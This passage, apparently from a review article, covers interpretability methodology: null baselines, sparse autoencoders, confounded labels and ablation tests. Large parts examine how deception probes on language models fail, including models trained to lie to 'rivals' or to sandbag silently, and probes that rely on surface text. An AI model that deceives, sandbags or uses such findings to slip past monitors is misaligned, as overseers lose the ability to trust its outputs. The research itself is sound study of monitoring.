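- Shuffled labels leave the network alone and break the link between each example and its label.

Some of these controls are useless for some tools. For example, if a linear probe is trained from scratch on rotated activations, its weights can rotate to match, and with the usual penalty on large weights it will score the same as a probe trained on the original activations. Rotation does test claims about individual neurons, because it mixes their activations together.

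To turn a null model into a statistical test, the researcher makes $B$ random versions of it, analyses each in the same way as the real network, and counts how many score at least as high. The p-value, roughly the chance of such a high score if the real network were just another random one, is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

With $B = 100$ null models and three null scores at least as high as the real one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. If no null score is that high, $p$ is 1/101, the smallest possible value for $B = 100$. Twenty null models can give a p-value as low as 1/21, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, so the test need not take much compute.

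The paper's opening example used a BERT with fully random weights and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. The team averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a probe to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe beat chance on held-out sentences, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. The network still turns "terrible" into the same starting vector every time, and the average over a sentence probably keeps some trace of its words. The probe can therefore learn from the labels which words go with bad reviews, which makes this a tool-supplied answer.

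The team then applied the test to the trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks. On sentiment, every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its later layers outperformed the random networks by a wider margin, and a larger sample might have confirmed the trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

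In a third experiment, the team looked for the latitude and longitude of places in the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. This time they kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network the difference between the two was far too large to be due to chance. The layers therefore learn something about geography, but a comparison with guessing would have credited them with a lot that was already in the word vectors.

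Methods that intervene on a network's activations can have the same problem as probes. The paper cites work in which such methods found explanations in random networks.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions of the active features. This training uses no labels. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually show a language model passages that activate the feature and ask for a description. They then give a language model the description and test whether it can predict where the feature is active.

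In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size, and with copies saved before training. Their lower baseline was a trained model that received fresh noise in place of each word's vector.

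In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the descriptions of features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well, and only the noise baseline fell near chance. The gap was wider in the smaller models. The descriptions of the random network's features were still accurate. If a feature of a random network is active only on the word "penguin", then "the word penguin" describes it perfectly. A high score therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder found something the network learned.

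Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differed in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, which they measured with entropy. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of two bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random networks. They tested only one family of models, and they claim only that average description scores can't show that autoencoders have found learned features, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

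It seems reasonable to ask for measures that are harder to satisfy than a good description. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies eight measures to more than 200 autoencoders. One tests how well a probe can classify examples of a human-labeled concept, such as positive sentiment, using only the single feature that best separates them. Another replaces features of "Paris" with those of "Tokyo" to test whether the model then outputs Japan as Paris's country but still outputs French as its language. Autoencoders that did better on older measures, such as how well they rebuild activations, did not reliably do better on these. Measures with known answers may also be able to tell trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from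 random ones.

However, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got high scores on several of these measures from autoencoders that were partly random. They used a trained target model but froze part of each autoencoder at its random starting values. One version froze each feature's direction, and another froze the weights that determine when each feature is active. A third let the directions move, but only within a set distance of where they started. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on labeled concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on the Paris-and-Tokyo kind of edit.

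These results are weaker evidence against the trained autoencoders than they look. The soft version matched the trained autoencoders on edits, but it could turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. With the directions fixed, the score on edits dropped to between 0.57 and 0.62. The fixed version still did about as well as the trained autoencoders on labeled concepts. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features, because among tens of thousands, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

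Heap and colleagues randomised the target model to test what the network had learned, while Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder to test what it had learned about a trained network. An autoencoder would have to beat both baselines before its scores were strong evidence, and researchers would still have to check the individual features.

### Control labels matched by position

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed their controls around a particular rival hypothesis. They took activations from a model's chain of thought and pasted them, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer the same question directly. They labeled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. The labels are therefore based on measured outcomes rather than guesses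 about what the activations contain.

A linear probe predicted these labels on held-out questions with a mean AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But activations from early in a chain of thought recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position in the chain.

They made two sets of control labels to deal with this. The first gives every activation at a given position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by working out the position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so a probe that used only those rates would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

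For Llama, the real probe scored 0.836 and the two control probes scored 0.615 and 0.552, giving selectivities of 0.221 and 0.284. Selectivity against the second control was positive for every task in both models, though only just for Qwen on a task about causal judgements, where the real probe scored 0.524. Position therefore doesn't explain most of the results.

Shuffling the labels across all positions would have been a weaker check. The control would have fallen to about 0.5, and a probe that read only position would have beaten it. The matched version avoids this because it preserves the suspected shortcut, the link between position and label.

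The shuffle leaves only the position shortcut in place, though, because it moves labels from one question to another. If the activations for easy questions recover the answer more often, a probe that detected easy questions would do well on the real labels and badly on both sets of control labels. The high selectivity is therefore good evidence that the probe doesn't rely on position, but the probe could still be relying on question difficulty.

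### Why a confound can pass

Suppose nearly all the false statements in a lie detector's dataset sound odd, and the probe detects only oddness. Its AUROC is 0.95 with the real labels, 0.50 with shuffled labels, and 0.60 when each subject is given one random label. On 100 random networks, its AUROC never exceeds 0.65, so its p-value is 1/101, the lowest possible with 100 networks. These numbers are made up, but any probe that detected oddness well would produce the same pattern.

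Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both truth and oddness. Randomising the weights removes the model's information about penguins and about which sentences are unusual. A language model should learn early which sentences are unusual, since it is trained to predict likely text. The probe passes both tests whether it reads truth or oddness, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1. In a similar case, a probe for types of reasoning passed a permutation test even though another property of the data matched its labels completely.

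Shuffled labels and randomised networks are still worth using as controls, because they can rule out luck and a probe that learns the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. A lie detector that fails these controls can be rejected without further tests. Testing whether a detector responds to oddness rather than falsehood would require a null model that keeps the network's information about which sentences sound odd but loses its information about which are true. A checkpoint from early in training might come close, if the model learned which sentences are likely before it learned many facts. But stopping training early can't cleanly remove one kind of knowledge, and it is usually easier to change the statements than the network.

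## Datasets in which rival hypotheses give different labels

Researchers training a lie detector can separate falsehood from oddness by adding odd truths and plausible falsehoods to their data. In other cases, researchers have not noticed that two labels coincide, or they cannot collect the examples that would separate them.

### An ally and a rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which two labels are identical on half of the data and opposite on the other half. A system prompt tells the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the letters and their meanings change on every trial so that a probe can't find the answer just by predicting the letter.

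The truth is the secret bit itself, and the prescribed answer is the bit that the rules tell the model to give:

| User | Truth | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, since the model is honest in those. A probe for the prescribed answer would get the same labels, so training would produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, and adding more ally trials cannot fix it.

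On rival trials the two descriptions make opposite predictions. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one where the bit is 0. As a truth detector, the probe has an AUROC of $P(s_1 > s_0)$. The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0, so as a detector of the prescribed answer the same probe has an AUROC of $P(s_0 > s_1)$. If ties count as half to each side, then

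$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

This follows from arithmetic for any probe, whatever it has learned, so it is not a finding about the model. A probe that scores very low as a truth detector therefore scores very high as a detector of the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, to play the game, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. The probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, averaged over three training runs and measured at the last layer. A second probe, trained on both ally and rival trials with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the bit in a form that a linear probe could use. Someone who saw only the first probe's score might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide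 the truth or had stopped representing it.

The second probe is not the first with its sign reversed. A reversed probe would rank rival trials correctly and ally trials backwards, whereas the second probe was trained on a mix of both to find one rule that works on either. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probes' directions was between 0.53 and 0.59, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite.

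Aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe picks up either. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Probes trained on these models' ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials, even though the labels had coincided just as completely in training.

In the comparison between 0.006 and 1.000, the mixed probe trained on about 700 examples and the ally probe on about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them at equal size. This matters little for whether the bit is decodable, but it leaves unclear how much of the gain came from separating the labels. Mixed training also needs rival trials with correct labels, which a team does not have if it has never caught the model it monitors lying.

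A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than something the model worked out. In a second version of the game, the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. When Jayabahu ran this version on a Gemma model that had been told to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. In the original game, it could already read the bit at layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computes the inferred bit, since a copied bit should be available sooner. But three attempts to use reward to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit failed, so nobody has reproduced the main result in this harder setting.

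### Two perfect probes that disagree

Researchers often compare prompts or stages of training by fitting a new probe to each and seeing how the scores differ. Jayabahu tried this on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. Probes refitted to the ally trials of each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which looks as if some wordings inverted the model's representation of the truth.

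A single probe, trained on one wording and then frozen, had AUROCs that ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000 on the other 14 wordings. For one of those wordings, the refitted and frozen probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. A probe could therefore score perfectly on the ally trials and get almost any result on the rival trials, and most of the apparent difference between wordings came from differences between the probes.

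Freezing a probe is not always the better choice. In one model, a probe trained on stated bits and then frozen fell as low as 0.282 on inferred bits, while a probe refitted to inferred bits reached 1.000. The frozen probe tests only whether the direction it already learned still works, while refitting tests whether any direction does. A researcher who reports only one of these results can easily mistake it for the other.

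### Three benchmarks and three types of reasoning

In Jayabahu's game the rival trials exist, and a researcher only has to include them. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied a case in which the dataset has no such examples. They wanted to know whether Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has different internal states for three types of reasoning. They took 250 questions from each of three public benchmarks:

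- LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, where the conclusion has to follow from the given statements.
- ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, for induction, which generalises from observed patterns.
- αNLI for abduction, where the task is to choose the better explanation of two observations.

A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning in held-out questions with 100 per cent accuracy. Sahoo and colleagues shuffled the labels 5,000 times to check that this was not luck, and got a p-value below 0.0002. But every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. A probe trained to identify the benchmark therefore had the same labels under different names, and necessarily scored 100 per cent too.

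They then tried to remove the influence of format. They used regression to predict each activation from the question's benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted this prediction from the activation and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. They concluded that format explained the whole separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remained.

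That conclusion doesn't follow. Leaving aside the options and the length, the best prediction of an activation from its benchmark is the average activation for that benchmark, so the procedure amounts to

$$r_i = h_i - \bar{h}_{b(i)}$$

where $h_i$ is the activation for question $i$ and $\bar{h}_{b(i)}$ is the average over all questions from the same benchmark. Because benchmark and reasoning type coincide, this is also the average over all questions of the same type. After the subtraction all three types have the same average, which leaves a linear probe with almost nothing to work with. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen had a perfect linear code for types of reasoning. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is about 1 for the original 100 per cent and about 1 again for the drop to chance.

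Sahoo and colleagues concede that the subtraction may have removed a real signal along with the format. They suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and the response length, but leave that for later work. They also repeated the original probe on LogiQA and ARC, the two benchmarks with four options per question, and its accuracy was still nearly perfect. The number of options therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the two benchmarks also differ in topic and vocabulary.

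As one of two further pieces of evidence, they compare the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of each type. The intended description was the closest match 42.5 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance, and they take this to mean that the model reasons in much the same way on every task. But if they scored all 750 answers, the gap is far too large to be luck, so the written reasoning does seem to vary a little with the benchmark.

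The other is a steering test, in which they added a vector to the model's activations as it ran, to push them from the average for one type of reasoning towards the average for another. They used at most 15 questions that the model had previously answered wrongly. With steering, it got 40.0 per cent of them right, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random vectors of the same size. Five of the random vectors apparently did at least as well as the real one, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286. With 15 questions, 40 per cent is six correct answers. A test this small could easily miss a real effect, so it can't establish that the direction has no influence on reasoning.

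The study shows that 100 per cent accuracy on these benchmarks is not evidence of separate codes for different types of reasoning. It is still unknown whether Qwen has such codes. Testing for them would require questions that have the same layout, vocabulary and number of options and differ only in the type of reasoning they need. Sahoo and colleagues recommend building such a benchmark.

### Held-out examples, contexts and hypotheses

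The reasoning probe and the ally-trained probe, the one with an AUROC of 0.080, had each passed a test on held-out data. The conclusions a held-out test can support depend on how its examples differ from the training examples.

- Held-out examples are new items from the same source. They test whether a probe has memorised particular items, or fitted noise in a small dataset. Held-out questions do no more than this for a verbalizer.
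- Held-out contexts have a different topic, wording or situation. They test whether a probe depends on something specific to the training context.
- A held-out hypothesis requires examples on which a named rival gives a different label from the preferred account. They test whether the probe follows that rival.

Jayabahu's rival trials test a held-out hypothesis for a probe trained on ally trials. A new context can do the same if it happens to break the link between the rival and the label, but researchers can't count on this.

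Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way of checking how much a change of context achieves. A simple classifier sees only a surface description of the text, such as counts of short runs of letters and words, and its score on the same task is the floor. The probe's score is then put on a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is the best possible score, or ceiling:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

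Garg applied this to Marks and Tegmark's probes, which classify statements as true or false. Two of their datasets consist of claims that one number is larger or smaller than another. The text classifier was 97 to 99 per cent accurate on held-out examples from these datasets, so a probe's success there shows very little about the model. When both were trained on the number claims and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier scored 49 per cent, which is chance, and the probes scored 97 per cent. With a ceiling of 1, this gives $U = (0.97 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49)$, or 0.94.

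The change of context therefore rules out the explanation that the probes had learned which words go with true statements about numbers. They could still be responding to how likely a statement is.

### Testing lie detectors on honest text

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the best-known deception probes in 2025 with pairs of instructions, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes. One system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply after both prompts, and the probe is trained to predict from the reply's activations which prompt came first. They leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't simply detect whether the finished statement is true. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.96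 to 0.999 on very different, held-out contexts, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation.

This impressive transfer makes it very unlikely that the probes depend on the subject matter of the training facts. But the inserted replies were true, so the training data contained no lies. The labels marked the instruction, in the hope that a probe for the instruction would also detect deception.

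Jayabahu tried a similar construction in the ally-and-rival game, using inserted replies that did not state the bit. The probe still identified the deceptive instruction with an AUROC of at least 0.989 on new examples from games it had seen in training. On new games and new wordings, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.95. None of the replies was a lie, so even a perfect score would not have been evidence that the probe detects lying.

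If the model writes its own replies, "the prompt asked for deception" and "the model lied" can come apart. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often they agree. Let $d_h$ be the fraction of replies that are lies under the honest instruction and $d_d$ the fraction under the deceptive one. With equally many trials of each, the two labels agree on a fraction

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_h) + d_d\right]$$

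of the trials. For Llama-3.1-8B, $d_h$ was 0.118 and $d_d$ was 0.688, so the labels agreed on 78.5 per cent of trials and the other 21.5 per cent could separate them. A more obedient model makes this harder. If a researcher wants 25 trials where the labels disagree, about 500 are enough when $\gamma$ is 0.95, and about 2,500 when it is 0.99. If the model always obeys, no number is enough. Working out $\gamma$ takes only the model's replies, so a team can do it before training any probe.

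Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the rival hypothesis directly. They wrote replies that resemble deception on the surface but that they regard as honest, and ran two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes on them. In some replies the model was sarcastic, or was playing a game in which the user had asked for wrong answers only. In others it recited a deceptive line as an actor, translated one, or spoke as an alien or a medieval peasant. The probes often raised false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that their probe partly depends on whether a scenario involves deception as a topic.

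Natarajan and colleagues told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe may have been responding to the conflict between the answer and the role. A probe trained on prompts about outright lies classified the same answer as honest.

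### Eight earlier probes and a change of prompt

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested eight earlier truth and lie probes on models playing 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. In the first version of the test, every true answer came from the ordinary assistant and every false one from a character. Most probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, but they could have achieved these scores using only information about the system prompt. In the second version, the team put the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so the prompt no longer indicated the label.

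The team also built three datasets that set truth against a specific rival. To test likelihood, they filled the prompt with wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which made the false answer the likelier one. To test the character's belief, they told the model that its character privately believes something false. To test compliance, they asked for an answer in square brackets and then offered a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe for truth should score near 1 on all three tests, and a probe for the rival should score near 0. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

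| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
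| The team's new training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores in the first two rows are respectable except when both answers follow the same prompt, where they drop below chance. All four older probes in the table fail the compliance test badly. They rank a wrong answer in the right brackets above a correct answer in the wrong ones, so truth must have overlapped with doing what the prompt asked in their training data. The only earlier probe that passed this test has its direction reversed and scored 0.196 on the version with different prompts.

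The new probe is also linear but differs in its training data. The team added questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer to a set of ordinary and negated facts, and labeled each answer by its correctness. In those questions, the wrong answer is both the compliant one and the more likely one. The probe's perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, since the team designed the data to separate truth from those rivals. Its score of 0.976 with a shared prompt is more informative because the characters and questions were new. But that test also sets truth against compliance and likelihood, so it would not reveal a rival that nobody has thought of. There probably is one, since on another model, Gemma 4, the follow-up question probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.171 with a shared prompt.

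### Taking the evidence out of the text

A detector for hidden deception should work when nothing in the text gives the deception away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes meant to detect biased answers, flattery of the user and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The researchers removed the tokens that reveal the behaviour, such as the system prompt that asks for it or reasoning that mentions it. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On those models, the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text, and the bias probe scored 0.58, compared with 0.74.

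Much of the original performance therefore came from information that a person could have found by reading the text. The probes may still be useful for checking a lot of text with little compute, but this result weakens the case that they detect a concealed state. Such a state may still exist. Training a model to sandbag silently may also change how it represents sandbagging, and a probe trained on another model could then miss it.

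*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. Guessing would score about 0.5, so a score below 0.10 means the probes consistently ranked malicious requests below harmless ones. As with the ally-trained probe, this is evidence that the probes depend strongly on something other than the intended property, possibly the remaining words.

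Comparing a probe with a text classifier gives a similar warning without deleting anything. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and income level from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94 to 98 per cent. Garg found that a classifier given only the conversation was right 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether Llama-2-Chat represents the user or only the words.

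### When a probe fails to transfer

A deception probe that works on one dataset and fails on the next may have learned a shortcut. Expecting it to transfer also assumes that the model represents deception as one thing and that both datasets label the same thing as deception. If either assumption is false, that could explain the failure instead.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that there are different kinds of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompts, facts, layers and selection of tokens. The choice of honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts for only 2.5 per cent. They then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative raised this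 to 0.721, and picking the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797. On a dataset where models lie under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374 and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

The 0.797 overstates performance, because the researchers picked each winning probe by its score on the test data, and the best of 16 will look good partly by luck. To check for this, they chose the winner on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent by chance, so the choice was not all luck. They also generated a new dataset for each type of deception. The probe made for that type ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

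Several probes did well on many of the generated datasets, and six of the 16 gave very similar scores. These results fit neither a single code for deception nor 16 separate ones. A model could have a handful of overlapping codes, or each prompt may introduce its own shortcut, and some shortcuts may happen to work on some datasets.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, report a sharper contrast in a model from Mistral. A linear probe about two-thirds of the way through the network had an AUROC of 0.84 on a game in which the model misleads users about itself, but only 0.13 when the model denied having dangerous knowledge. The linear probe's average AUROC over four datasets and two depths was 0.47. When they trained and tested a separate probe within each dataset, the average was 0.93.

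The high score within each dataset could mean that the activations contain information about deception and the transferred probe relies on the wrong features. It could also reflect an accidental regularity, because a probe trained within a dataset can learn anything that separates its lies from its honest replies. Moustafa and colleagues also took the activations for the within-dataset probes after a follow-up question about deception, which makes the comparison with the transferred probe less direct. Several real kinds of deception would produce good scores within datasets and poor transfer between them, but so would one shortcut per dataset. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test rival hypotheses within each type of deception, for instance by comparing concealment with innocent silence on the same subject.

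Datasets sometimes differ in what they count as deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* labels a medieval physician's false claim as a lie, because it contradicts the model's default belief and could mislead a user whatever the reason for it. Gupta and colleagues label a medieval peasant's false claim as honest, because the character doesn't know it is false and nobody intends to deceive. Both choices are reasonable, but a probe that passes one test will tend to fail the other. A team has to decide which kind of deception it wants to detect before treating a failure as evidence against a probe.

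### How the wrong labels hid a simple code in Othello-GPT

Labels can also make a representation look more complicated than it is. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs, and each flips any line of the opponent's discs they trap to their own colour. Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board. To test whether it kept track of the board anyway, the team that built it trained linear and nonlinear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Only the nonlinear probes did this well, so the team concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

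In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", for the discs of the player to move and those of the opponent. At its best layer, a linear probe was 75.0 per cent accurate with the old labels and 99.6 per cent with the new ones. The best nonlinear probe had reached 98.7 per cent with the old labels. A linear probe on a network with random weights reached no more than 37 per cent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found this difference between the two sets of labels, with accuracies of up to 99.5 per cent for the new ones.

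Some algebra explains the gap. For an occupied square, let $m$ be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let $t$ be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. If $c$ is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can read $m$ or $t$ and add them, but it can't multiply them. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, so it could recover the colours even though the network stored something simpler. The ally-and-rival game has the same structure, since the truth is the prescribed answer for an ally and the opposite of that answer for a rival.

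The linear probe's 75 per cent accuracy was poor evidence of even a partial map of the board. Garg built a baseline classifier that uses which player placed each disc but ignores every flip. On black, white and empty squares, it was 80 per cent accurate, while the linear probe scored 74 per cent in the same analysis. With the "mine" and "yours" labels, the baseline scored 81 per cent and the linear probe 99 per cent, so the network must also keep track of the flips.

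Linear probes did poorly with the old black and white labels because the data included both players' turns. If the researchers had trained and tested their probes only on positions where black was to move, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label on every square. A linear probe would have scored close to 100 per cent, and that score would have looked like good evidence that Othello-GPT stores the colours of the discs.

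## Interventions on what a tool has found

A probe's score is only a correlation, however carefully researchers choose the dataset. To find out whether the target model uses what the probe detects, they can change an activation while the model is running and see how its behavior changes. If moving the activation along a probe's "falsehood" direction makes the model reject a claim it would otherwise have accepted, the probe seems to have found something that affects the model's answers. An intervention like this might avoid the circularity, because training a probe to agree with its labels can't make the target model respond to the probe's direction.

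### Ablation, steering and interchange

Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 along the direction in question, so that $v \cdot h$ is how far the activation $h$ extends along it. There are three common interventions:

- Ablation deletes the direction: $h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$.
- Steering pushes the activation along it by a chosen amount: $h' = h + \alpha v$.
- An interchange intervention, or activation patch, copies the value from a run on another input: $h'_B = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$.

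Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with the sentences "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Suppose, unrealistically, that an activation has only two numbers. It is (3, 1) for the Eiffel Tower and (−2, 4) for the Colosseum, and the direction $v$ is (1, 0). Ablation changes the Colosseum's activation to (0, 4), steering with $\alpha = 4$ changes it to (2, 4), and an interchange with the Eiffel Tower changes it to (3, 4). If the model then completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris", the first number seems to encode the city.

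The direction takes the value 3 on a real input, which is an advantage over steering. But the combination (3, 4) may never occur on any real input, and the model may respond to it in a way it never normally would.

### Refitting the probe after ablation

Researchers often take a large drop in performance after ablation as evidence that the model needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail in a model that stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the probe uses the first copy, ablation leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second copy. If the later layers use the first copy, the model fails even though $y$ is still there. If they use the second, its performance doesn't change even though it needs $y$.

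Jiang trained 60 small networks of five types on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones so far (parity), composing permutations, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

A more thorough method deletes the new probe's direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Deleting the whole set removed 78 to 98 per cent of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9 per cent. The single-direction test had therefore made important information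 look irrelevant.

In most runs, the probes were still above chance when the limit of 100 deleted directions, out of 128, was reached. In one type of network, the LSTM, new probes for parity still had an average accuracy of 0.859 after the deletions, although the networks had lost 96.5 per cent of their accuracy above chance. This is good evidence that the LSTMs needed the deleted directions, but by Jiang's own standard it can't establish that they needed the parity information, because the probes could still read much of it. In another type of network, Mamba, a new probe scored 0.514 after 23 deletions, about the same as guessing, but the network solved the task as well as before. It may have kept the parity in a form that linear probes can't read.

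### Random directions as a baseline

Any change to an activation can disturb a model, so researchers repeat the intervention with random directions. The comparison is fair only if the random changes are about as large as the real one. Deleting 100 random directions from the bracket-tracking networks removed 31 to 64 per cent of their accuracy above chance, so a large drop after deleting 100 of the probe's directions is weak evidence that the networks use them. The evidence is much clearer with 32 directions, where the transformers lost 83 per cent when Jiang deleted the probe's directions and 4 per cent when the directions were random.

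Activations also vary more along some directions than others, and ablating a direction along which they hardly vary has little effect, whatever that direction represents. In a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Ablating the probe's direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02 per cent, which is no evidence either way about whether the model used it. Jiang therefore also ablated random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's, and this never reduced accuracy by more than 0.4 per cent. In steering, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same length, as in the test on types of reasoning.

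A random baseline can rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. This is a fairly weak test, because a random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses. If the model relies on how odd a sentence sounds to judge it, intervening along a direction for oddness will have a much larger effect than intervening along random directions. A team building a lie detector could run a stronger test by training a second probe on oddness and intervening along its direction too.

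### Success through a dormant pathway

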